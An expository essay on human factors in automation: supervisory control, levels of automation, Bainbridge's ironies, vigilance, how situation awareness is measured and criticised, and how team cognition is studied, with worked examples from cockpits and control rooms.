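# How automation changes what human teams know and decide

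## What automation leaves people to do

Automation means that a machine does a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. An automatic gearbox counts, since drivers once changed every gear by hand, and so does the computer that holds a chemical reactor at a set temperature. In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan also defines it by its purpose, which is to perform tasks for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than they could do them directly.

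Automation seldom removes people entirely. An operator still starts the system, monitors it and steps in when it goes wrong, which is a different job from running the plant by hand. Most research on this job belongs to human factors, the discipline concerned with the fit between people and equipment.

### Supervisory control

The usual name for the new job is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run under automatic control. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by measuring the process through its own sensors, acting on it and measuring again, while the person only sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. A looser sense also includes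 computers that only condense data for a display or expand a short command into detailed actions. The term compares the person to an office supervisor, who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the details and receives summaries from them.

A simple example is an elevator operator. The doors close automatically, but an operator who sees a passenger about to step in can override the machine by pressing the "door open" button. A nuclear power station has the same structure on a much larger scale. In an extreme abnormality, an electronic trigger inserts boron rods into the reactor and injects coolant at high pressure. The control room staff must then take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely themselves.

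In both places the supervisor repeats a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. (Sheridan's own later list has six steps because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it.) The supervisor makes small adjustments in quick succession while monitoring, but applies lessons to plans only at long intervals. The work is intermittent and more mental than manual.

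People were left to handle abnormal cases partly because engineers could not write down the equations and criteria that a computer would need to manage them. Sheridan and Hennessy gave this as part of the reason for a common belief in 1984 that people were far better than any computer at managing non-routine situations.

### Stages, levels and degree of automation

A machine can take over a little of a task or nearly all of it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their manipulators under different degrees of automation. Researchers took from it a scale that grades machines by how much say the person keeps. Near the bottom, the machine offers options and the person picks one. Higher up, the machine picks an option and carries it out if the person approves. Above that, it goes ahead unless the person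 vetoes, and at the top it acts without any consent. Moving from approval to veto means that the machine goes ahead, rather than waits, when the operator isn't paying attention.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the task that the machine performs. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor that draws attention to an abnormal symptom works at the first stage. Software that combines symptoms into a diagnosis works at the second, software that recommends a treatment at the third, and an automatic infusion pump at the fourth. The level of automation can differ from stage to stage, so a doctor may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis.

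Degree of automation combines the two dimensions, level and stage. A system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within the same stage, reaches a later stage, or both. Three parking aids illustrate this ranking.

| Device | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing camera | machine | driver | driver | driver | 1 |
| Parking sensor with a quickening beep | machine | machine | driver | driver | 2 |
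| Self-parking system | machine | machine | machine, once the driver agrees | machine | 3 |

The camera supplies a view that the driver uses to judge distance. The sensor calculates how close the car is from its measurement, which is analysis, and the driver still decides when to stop. The self-parking system works out a path and steers along it. Parking with no aid would have rank 0.

These ranks show only the order of the devices; the third is not three times as automated as the first. Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked at all. Suppose one system analyses the gap completely and reports only that the car will fit, while another does little analysis but suggests a few possible paths. The first works at a higher level and the second at a later stage, and there is no agreed rule for weighing level against stage.

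There is also a more basic doubt about the scheme. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind, which derive from theories of how a person processes information, may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, and that predictions often fail to match observations. Stages and levels are useful for describing what a machine does, but whether they also predict what happens to the person has to be tested empirically.

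### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the division of labour from the perspective of the person who does the tasks that automation leaves over. The five-page paper draws on earlier research, mostly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft, and reports no new experiment.

The argument begins with designers, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to design the operator out. But designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, for which the designer may have provided little support. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called it automation abuse when designers and managers automate functions without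 due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role is a by-product of the automation.

According to Bainbridge, automation mainly leaves people two tasks, which are watching that the automatic system works and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it does not. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with very few adjustments. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skill of this sort fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now be a novice. The evidence for this fading belongs with the later research on skill loss. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a swing in the output means that the plant is faulty or only that the last adjustment was clumsy. People take over mostly when something has already gone wrong, which requires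 more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but by then the operator is likely to be less skilled and busier.

Knowledge of how the plant behaves also depends on practice. People easily recall what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

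Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they went beyond the readings to form predictions and partial decisions, including about what they themselves would do next. Later researchers treat much of this as situation awareness, the grasp of what matters in a changing situation, what it means and what will follow. An operator who has to take over within seconds has no time to build up this knowledge and must act on very little information.

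Bainbridge thought watching was close to impossible, though it might seem the easier of the two tasks. Her first reason was that people miss more the longer they watch, a problem that drew attention in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as the watch went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. In his laboratory Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour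 session. This fall is called the vigilance decrement. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about exactly what declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of experiments and find three possibilities. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may see as well as before but become more reluctant to report doubtful cases, or they may stop attending part of the time. The third is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the first two. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes two competing views of the cause: monotony lets attention drift to other things, or the effort of attending uses up a limited resource. The practical findings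 are less disputed. In Mackworth's experiments, a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decrement, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. The experiments support only the weaker claim that attention declines. In a few studies with 6 to 36 sources to watch, the decline over several hours was slight or absent, though the observers missed signals throughout. Her argument largely holds even so, because a plant operator may get only one signal in a month, and missing it could matter.

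Adding an alarm does not remove the need for monitoring, because someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators will not effectively check a machine that has run well for a long time, a problem that later research calls complacency. Making them write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for a drift until the drift is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

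Her more serious objection is that the operator is supposed to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement is inadequate for these decisions, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement of them should be trusted.

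Operators may need more training as automation improves, because they rarely have to intervene and so get almost no practice at it. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow written procedures and then relied on them to supply the intelligence that the procedures lacked.

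These problems are more serious in some plants than in others. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice during their normal work. Bainbridge also cites experiments in which automation clearly helped. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. Her argument is strongest for systems, such as an aircraft in flight, that rarely fail, can't simply be switched off, and leave little time to think.

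### From one operator to a team

Bainbridge wrote mostly about one operator and one process, but control rooms, cockpits and warships usually have several people at work. Adding a second person does not necessarily make up for the skills the first has lost. Bainbridge points out that a supervisor called in during an emergency will be no better prepared than the operator if the supervisor has not been practising either.

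Teams also raise questions that single operators do not, such as who knows what. In large teams spread over several places, each member has only a partial view, and a good decision depends on how the members combine those views, according to *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter of a National Academies report. Some researchers therefore locate a team's thinking more in the exchanges between its members than in the knowledge they all hold. On that view, a machine that takes over one member's task could change what the others find out, even if their own tasks stay the same.

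People who work together also rely on being able to predict one another and on common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them communicate in few words. It is an open question how far a machine can take part in either. Bainbridge had already described a simple form of this difficulty, writing that people who do not know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, face the same problems as a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what.

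## Situation awareness and how it is measured

Most researchers who study whether a machine has changed what its operators know measure situation awareness, using the definition that the American engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. Endsley divides it into three levels. Level 1 is the perception of elements in the environment "within a volume of time and space", level 2 is the comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is the projection of their status in the near future. The "volume" is the region and period that the job concerns, which for an air traffic controller might be one sector of the sky and the next ten minutes.

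Fuel management on an aircraft illustrates the three levels. Suppose the engines draw 900 litres a minute from a tank, and two pumps refill it at 600 and 300 litres a minute, so the amount of fuel stays constant. The tank contains 2,100 litres and must not drop below 2,000. Then the smaller pump stops. An operator with level 1 awareness has seen that the pump's light is off and that the gauge reads 2,100. At level 2, the operator understands that the tank is now losing 300 litres a minute. At level 3, the operator expects the tank to reach the limit in 20 seconds, because it has only 100 litres to spare.

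Someone can manage one level and fail at the next, and the remedy depends on which level fails. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley, not Mica, and Clark, 2025) suggests that a display could add alerts when perception is poor, combine readings when comprehension is poor and show forecasts when projection is poor. The levels are not a strict sequence, because projection also guides perception. An operator who expects the tank to run low, for example, will look at its gauge sooner. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes a rival model in which expectations guide what people look for and what they find changes their expectations.

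### Awareness, attention, workload and decisions

Attention is the selection of some things over others, and awareness is partly a result of it. However, an operator may look straight at a gauge while thinking about something else and be unable to report the reading a moment later. Workload is how much a task demands of a person. A bored supervisor with little to do may not know what the plant is doing, while a busy controller may know where every aircraft is. General knowledge, such as which pumps feed which tank, lasts from one shift to the next, while awareness includes current facts, such as which pump has just stopped. Comprehension draws on both, so a trainee who sees that the pump has stopped may not know enough about the plant to realise what that means.

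Good awareness does not guarantee a good decision, so outcomes are an unreliable measure of awareness. The fuel operator may know that the tank will cross its limit in 20 seconds and respond by draining a reserve that the aircraft needs for landing. Another operator may not have noticed the stopped pump but switch on a spare one because the checklist happens to call for it at that minute.

### Freezing the simulation

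Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests knowledge directly. The experimenters analyse the goals of the job, work out what an operator needs to know to meet them, and write questions about it. Participants practise the task with the interruptions. During the real run, the simulation freezes at an unannounced moment and the screens go blank. The participant answers questions about the situation at that moment, and then the run resumes.

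The freezes come at random times because people who knew when to expect the questions could memorise the display. *Measuring Situation Awareness* lists the usual rules: no freeze in the first three minutes, three to six minutes between freezes, at least two or three freezes in a run, and about 10 to 15 questions within two minutes at each. In *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, which describes the method for air traffic controllers, the controllers begin every freeze by marking the aircraft on an empty map of their sector. The experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's own record. No record exists yet for questions about the future, so an experienced observer judges what someone with perfect knowledge of the situation would expect.

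Smith and colleagues used a version of this method with 31 volunteers on a simplified flight task that NASA designed for non-pilots. They stopped a 24-minute run twelve times, more often than the usual rules allow, and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. An experimenter might score one such freeze, shortened here to six questions, as follows.

| Level | Question | Answer | True state | Score |
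|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is pump 2 running? | No | No | 1 |
| Perception | Is the autopilot on? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is the level in tank A falling? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Comprehension | Is the level in tank B rising? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Projection | Will tank A be below its limit in 30 seconds? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | Will tank B be above its limit in 30 seconds? | Yes | No | 0 |

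The operator's total is 3 out of 6, which is what guessing would give on average. The total hides the fact that the operator knew pump 2 had stopped but did not realise tank A was running down. A louder pump alarm would not help this operator, but a display of net flow might. Two questions per level are too few to be sure what the operator knew, since a guesser would get both right one time in four. With six questions per level, as Smith and colleagues used, a guesser would get them all right only one time in 64.

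SAGAT is mostly limited to simulators because nobody can pause a real flight to ask questions. Even in a simulator, the interruptions might disturb the awareness they are meant to measure. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reported two studies in which the interruptions did not affect performance, and Endsley's later meta-analysis found no harm in any of the 11 studies that had checked for it. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods worried that the questions could also give operators hints, which might happen even when performance doesn't change. For example, a question about pump 2 hints that pump 2 matters, and it may bring back a memory that the operator would not otherwise have used.

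The method also depends on what people can recall in front of a blank screen. An experienced operator may remember little of the information but know exactly where to look for it. *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2021) describes three experiments in which people controlled simulated air traffic with the help of a talking software agent. SAGAT scores were unusually low, although the participants performed well and made good decisions. Bogg concluded that decisions are the more accurate measure of awareness. But the agent could recommend actions, so participants may have made good decisions by following its advice while knowing little about the situation. A measure based on decisions would also give a full score to the fuel operator who made the right decision because of the checklist.

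### Questions during the task, ratings and body signals

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The operator gets one question at a time and may put it off until there is a free moment. Experimenters record the speed and accuracy of each answer, so an operator who knows where to look for the information also does well. Because people accept questions when they are least busy, SPAM misses the moments when awareness is most likely to suffer. Answering also takes attention away from the job. In Endsley's meta-analysis, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload.

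Endsley also counted how often each method detected a difference that the experimenters had expected, for instance between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94 percent of the studies that had used it as intended, and SPAM in 64 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because a study counted as a success if any one of its comparisons was significant (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*).

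It is much easier to ask people how aware they were. *Situation awareness measurement*, by Salmon and colleagues, traces the best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), to work by Taylor in 1990. After the task, participants rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they could give. The score is understanding minus the gap between demand and supply, so it depends partly on workload. But people cannot report what they failed to notice. Someone who never saw a pump stop may feel fully informed, and someone whose run went well may rate their awareness higher for that reason alone. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that most studies report no significant correlation between SART and tests with right and wrong answers. The ratings seem to measure confidence, which is still worth knowing because a wrongly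 confident operator has little reason to check.

Expert observers can also rate people's situation awareness from their behaviour, a method most common in medicine. Observers often agree less about awareness than about skills such as communication, presumably because they can't see what another person knows.

Physiological measures don't interrupt the task or rely on anyone's opinion. Eye tracking records where people look, which gives some evidence of what they perceive but little evidence of what they understand. Even the link to perception is loose. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Heart rate and pupil size also change with workload and stress, so a change in either may not reflect situation awareness.

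Smith and colleagues tried to predict each person's freeze scores more accurately by combining six kinds of sensor, including eye tracking, brain activity, heart rate and breathing. They tested their statistical models on data not used to fit them. On their scale, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average score every time. The models scored 0.36 for total awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. An automatic system with these sensors could therefore estimate an operator's general awareness to some extent, but not whether the operator had understood the situation. Oddly, projection was easier to predict than comprehension, which it is supposed to depend on. Perhaps the signals reflect a general state, such as engagement with the task, more than what someone knows.

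*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate situation awareness without sensors on the body. In the simulation, a person comes home to find that most objects in the house have moved, and walks through the rooms with a robot following. The robot tracks the person's position and which way their torso faces, and fills in a likely path for the stretches it cannot see. It then assumes that the person knows about every object that would have been in view along the way. If the person decides to cook, the robot can mention a moved pan that they probably missed. This method estimates only level 1, and the wartime radar observers who missed blips on the screens they were watching are a reason to doubt that people notice everything in view.

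### Whether the concept explains anything

Some critics think that better measurement is beside the point, because the concept only renames what it is meant to explain. Accident investigators often write that a crew "lost situation awareness". Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted awareness as the description of a phenomenon that needs explaining, and warned against treating it as a cause. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

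1. Investigators conclude that the crew lost awareness because the crew acted wrongly.
2. They then give the loss of awareness as the reason why the crew acted wrongly.
3. An explanation needs some support apart from the event that it explains.
4. So "lost awareness" is another name for the error, and the cause is still unknown.

Flach called awareness, used in this way, a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would hold research back. An investigator who is satisfied with that answer may never ask why the display made a stopped pump so hard to notice.

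Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) broadened the criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. They used "folk model" to mean an everyday explanation that science has adopted without proper testing. Their main example was complacency, but they and other critics made the same complaint about situation awareness, workload and trust. They argued that folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were not meant to cover.

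Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that many experiments already measure awareness, workload and trust through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and treat all three as distinct from performance. If they are right, step 1 is false for laboratory studies. In a SAGAT study, a wrong answer about the tank is evidence of poor awareness, even if the person has made no error in the task. The three levels are also an attempt to break awareness into measurable parts. The theory can also be shown to be wrong, because if awareness helps performance, people with high awareness scores should perform better, and experimenters can check whether they do.

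I think the reply works for experiments but does little for accident reports. Nobody paused the flight to question the crew, so the investigator usually has only the error as evidence, and Flach's argument still applies. A correlation between awareness scores and performance also doesn't show that awareness causes good performance, since skilled people may do better on both.

### How well awareness predicts performance

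Endsley's meta-analysis, published online in 2019, found an average correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With an older variant that asks its questions only at the end of a trial, the overall average was also 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the same papers and found 0.29.

The two analyses differ mainly in which results they averaged. Endsley argued that awareness of one thing need not help with every part of a job, which is surely right, since knowing the fuel level does not improve radio calls. But the analysis included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, and treated the rest as irrelevant. That kind of filter removes 124 of the 241 correlations in the 38 papers.

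Significance is a poor test of relevance, especially in small studies, and the median study here had 24 participants. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the one-sided test that Endsley used, and about 0.27 to count as nearly significant. Smaller correlations are left out of the average, so a study of that size could not bring it below 0.27, even if awareness had no effect on performance.

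Endsley also scored each paper on whether awareness predicted performance, and a single significant result was enough for the full score. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41 percent chance of a significant result from one test. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent, so researchers could improve their chance of a full score just by running more tests. This is a statistical form of the circularity Flach described, because a theory is hard to refute when measurements are counted or ignored based on their results.

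Even 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues found another 139 tests, in 14 of the papers, that the original researchers had left unreported or described only as not significant. The group's full review (Bakdash and colleagues, 2021) put the figure at 0.26, based on 678 correlations from 77 papers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in performance associated with awareness, about 7 percent at 0.26 and 21 percent at 0.46. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

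The correlation between measured awareness and performance may be weak partly because the tests are noisy, which lowers any correlation. Performance also depends on much besides awareness. Researchers could address Endsley's point about relevance by deciding in advance which questions match which part of the job, such as fuel questions for fuel control, and then reporting every result.

The correlation between awareness and performance also varies widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues give a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual correlations, so awareness may matter a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Researchers often judge training, displays and automation by awareness scores alone. Because the correlation can be so weak, a new display could raise those scores without changing performance, and researchers who measured only awareness would count it as an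 improvement.

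## Shared understanding in a human team

Endsley's definition of situation awareness describes what one person knows. In a crew or control room, though, a fact that one member knows may be useful only to another. *State of Science* (Roberts, Webster and colleagues, 2021) defines a team as two or more people with specific roles who depend on and adapt to one another in pursuit of a common goal. Team cognition is the general name for a team's knowing, remembering and deciding. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) count more than 50 terms that researchers have used for it. Most belong to one of a few accounts, which differ on where a team's knowledge is.

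### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990, after noticing that expert teams can often coordinate without talking. They suggested that the members could predict one another because they had similar models. In Bisbey's example of a surgical team, nurses and physicians with a shared model anticipate each other's needs and know whom to look to when a problem arises.

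Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993, cited in Lim and Klein, 2006) proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four mental models. These cover the equipment, the task, how the members interact, and the members themselves. Later researchers usually merge them into two, taskwork and teamwork.

"Shared" understanding can mean that the team members agree or that they are all correct. Suppose that the captain and first officer of each of two aircraft separately answer five questions about their fuel system.

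| Question | Correct answer | Crew 1, captain | Crew 1, first officer | Crew 2, captain | Crew 2, first officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does pump 2 fill tank A? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must tank A stay above 2,000 litres? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the spare pump start by itself? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can tank B refill tank A? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it the first officer's job to watch the fuel? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

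Crew 1 scores 5 out of 5 for agreement and 2 out of 5 for accuracy. If pump 2 stops, neither pilot will switch on the spare, and neither will find it odd that the other hasn't. In crew 2, each pilot scores 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but they agree on only three answers. Their disagreement is useful if they talk, because it shows them that one of them is wrong about the spare pump.

The last question differs from the rest because agreement can be enough to make a division of labour work, whereas it doesn't affect whether a pump starts. If both pilots in crew 1 wrongly think that watching the fuel is the captain's job, the captain will presumably watch it, and the mistake may do little harm.

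Accuracy also limits how far two people can disagree. If their accuracy scores are *a* and *b*, they must agree on at least a fraction *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions, which for crew 2 is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Two people who answer every question correctly must therefore agree on all of them, but full agreement doesn't guarantee that any of their answers are correct. Agreement and accuracy will tend to rise together in well-trained teams, which may be why they predicted performance about equally well in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's data, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.34.

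Studies often ask each team member to rate how closely pairs of ideas from the task are related, and seldom use yes-or-no questions. A computer program turns each member's ratings into a network. Researchers compare the members' networks with one another to measure agreement, and with an expert's network to measure accuracy.

### Transactive memory

Between them, the pilots of crew 2 have the correct answer to every question, but to use it they would need to know which of them to believe about the spare pump and which about tank B. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner published the idea of transactive memory, which combines the knowledge that different members hold separately with an awareness of who knows what. On this account, members do not need to know the same things, and a team whose members all did would be wasting some of its capacity.

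Many studies measure transactive memory with a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. Members rate how specialised their knowledge is, how far they trust one another's knowledge and how smoothly they coordinate. The answers reflect members' beliefs about the team, so a team that is wrong about who its experts are could still score well.

### Team situation awareness and common ground

Mental models and transactive memory mostly concern lasting knowledge, whereas team situation awareness concerns the present, including who has noticed what. Some researchers look for a picture of the situation that all members share. Others, who use the term distributed situation awareness, expect each member to hold a different part of the picture. They also count displays and other equipment as holding parts.

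*Technology as Teammate* (2016) cites an experiment by Kitchin and Baber in which teams had to detect a rogue vehicle. Teams whose members were aware of different things did better than teams whose members were aware of largely the same things. So a high overlap between members' answers in a freeze test would not always be a good sign, because it could mean that they were all watching the same gauge.

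Two people can know the same fact without either knowing that the other knows it. Common ground, the shared basis that lets people communicate in few words, includes knowing what the others know. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a relay runner who says only "stick" and relies on the next runner to reach back for the baton. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process of checking and repair, because people continually lose it as events move on and each of them sees different things.

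They describe a typical way of losing it, which they call the fundamental common ground breakdown:

1. One person believes that another knows something.
2. The other does not know it, and does not know that there is anything to ask about.
3. The other therefore does not ask.
4. The first person takes the lack of a question as a sign that the other knows.

On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, a dispatcher and the captain agreed on a new route to avoid a line of thunderstorms, but an air traffic controller further along put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming the controller knew about the storms. The controller did not have complete weather data for the area, and neither checked what the other knew. The storms trapped the aircraft to the south, where it circled until fuel ran low and the crew flew through the weather to land.

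### Distributed cognition

The accounts so far place knowledge mainly in people, though distributed situation awareness also includes equipment. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) drew on more than 100 flights as an observer to explain how a crew keeps track of its speeds before landing. He treated the whole cockpit, including pilots, instruments and paper, as the system that remembers.

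An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so the crew extends panels called slats and flaps as the aircraft slows down. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. In a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a panel, finds the card for that weight in a booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. The crew marks these speeds on both airspeed dials by sliding small markers called speed bugs around the edge. Each pilot then checks the markers against the card and against the other pilot's dial. From then on, the pilots can compare a needle with a marker instead of recalling a number.

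Hollan and Hutchins set the boundary of such a system by function, so it includes anything that takes part in the remembering, wherever it is. The card and the markers therefore belong to the system, even if we say that only the pilots "remember". Without the card and the markers, the pilots would know just as much about flying, but the crew would be more likely to get a speed wrong, and a test of the pilots' knowledge would not detect that change.

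The cockpit procedure also has separate checks for disagreement and inaccuracy. Comparing the two dials reveals a marker that one pilot has set wrongly. If the crew chose the card for the wrong weight, both dials would still match each other and the card, so to catch that error the pilots have to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the panel a few inches above it.

### Overlap or interaction

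*Interactive team cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues, 2013) makes three claims: team cognition is an activity, not a property or product of the team; researchers should measure it at the level of the team; and it cannot be separated from its context. The paper rejects the idea that team cognition consists mainly of similar knowledge held by different people. *Team Cognition as Interaction* states the same view more bluntly, locating team cognition in the interactions themselves.

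The dispute affects what researchers measure. Those who emphasise overlap would test each member separately and calculate how similar or accurate the answers are. Those who emphasise interaction would record the team at work, including who tells whom what and when, and how this pattern changes when something unexpected happens.

*Technology as Teammate* cites two findings that favour interaction as a cause of better performance. In one, experimenters disrupted how some teams interacted during training, and these teams later performed better than undisrupted teams. In the other, teams improved throughout a series of missions, but their knowledge changed mainly in the early missions, while their interaction kept changing for longer. Neither result rules out knowledge as a cause. The disrupted teams may have learned more about their teammates, and a test of facts about the task may stop detecting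 progress before people stop learning.

Two crews could have identical scores on every test of knowledge and still perform differently. Suppose that in both crews, the first officer sees that a tank is draining while the captain, who hasn't noticed, is talking to air traffic control. One first officer waits for a pause and tells the captain, while the other says nothing until the tank is below its limit. Both crews had the same overlap in knowledge when the tank began to drain, so the overlap cannot explain why one crew did better. The difference would be obvious in a record of how each crew interacted.

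A defender of shared mental models could reply that the tests were too narrow. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) divides communication into three problems: what to convey, to whom, and when. Perhaps only the first officer who spoke up knew when to speak, in which case the crews' knowledge was not identical. This may often be true, but researchers would have to test for this knowledge beforehand. If they infer that it was missing from the silence, they repeat the circular reasoning that Flach criticised in accident reports.

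The interaction account also has difficulty with the silent crew. The first officer's silence is a failure if the captain doesn't know about the tank, but good teamwork if the captain does, since talking would only interrupt the call. A recording of the cockpit would sound the same in both cases, so a researcher has to find out what the captain knew. The recording also wouldn't show whether the first officer was silent for another reason, such as being busy or afraid to interrupt.

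Klein and colleagues describe a real crew in a flight simulator whose communication failed because the first officer was wrong about what the others knew. The researchers had simulated a fuel leak in one wing, but the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make that wing lighter and asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he could still keep it level, and he assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real, although together they already had all the knowledge they needed.

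The example suggests that overlapping knowledge is not enough for a team to act well, and that a team's interaction is hard to interpret without knowing what its members know. Knowledge and interaction also produce each other over time, because people learn about their teammates by working with them and then use what they have learned.

### How well shared cognition predicts performance

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams. The average correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.33, or 0.38 after a correction for imprecise measurement. When a study gave several estimates of the same relationship, they averaged them. This avoids the filter that inflated Endsley's figure for awareness, but it can't recover unreported results. The corrected correlation was 0.44 when people judged the team's performance and 0.31 when the measure was objective, such as the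 number of targets destroyed. The lower figure is safer because someone who sees a crew working smoothly may rate its performance highly for that reason alone.

In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies and found a corrected correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a team with above-average cognition would perform above average about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The correlation varies by setting, and most of the true values probably lie between 0.16 and 0.55. Team cohesion and behaviour such as planning and coordination together accounted for 12 percent of the variation in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 17 percent.

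*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) also reports 0.35, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because its 107 studies and sample of 7,778 almost exactly match the 107 results and 7,775 teams behind the 2017 figure for performance.

These figures do not settle the dispute about interaction. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) gives a correlation of 0.42 between team performance and information sharing, which is a form of interaction. That is 0.07 higher than the figure for cognition, but the two figures come from different meta-analyses, and the gap could reflect differences in the teams or the measures.

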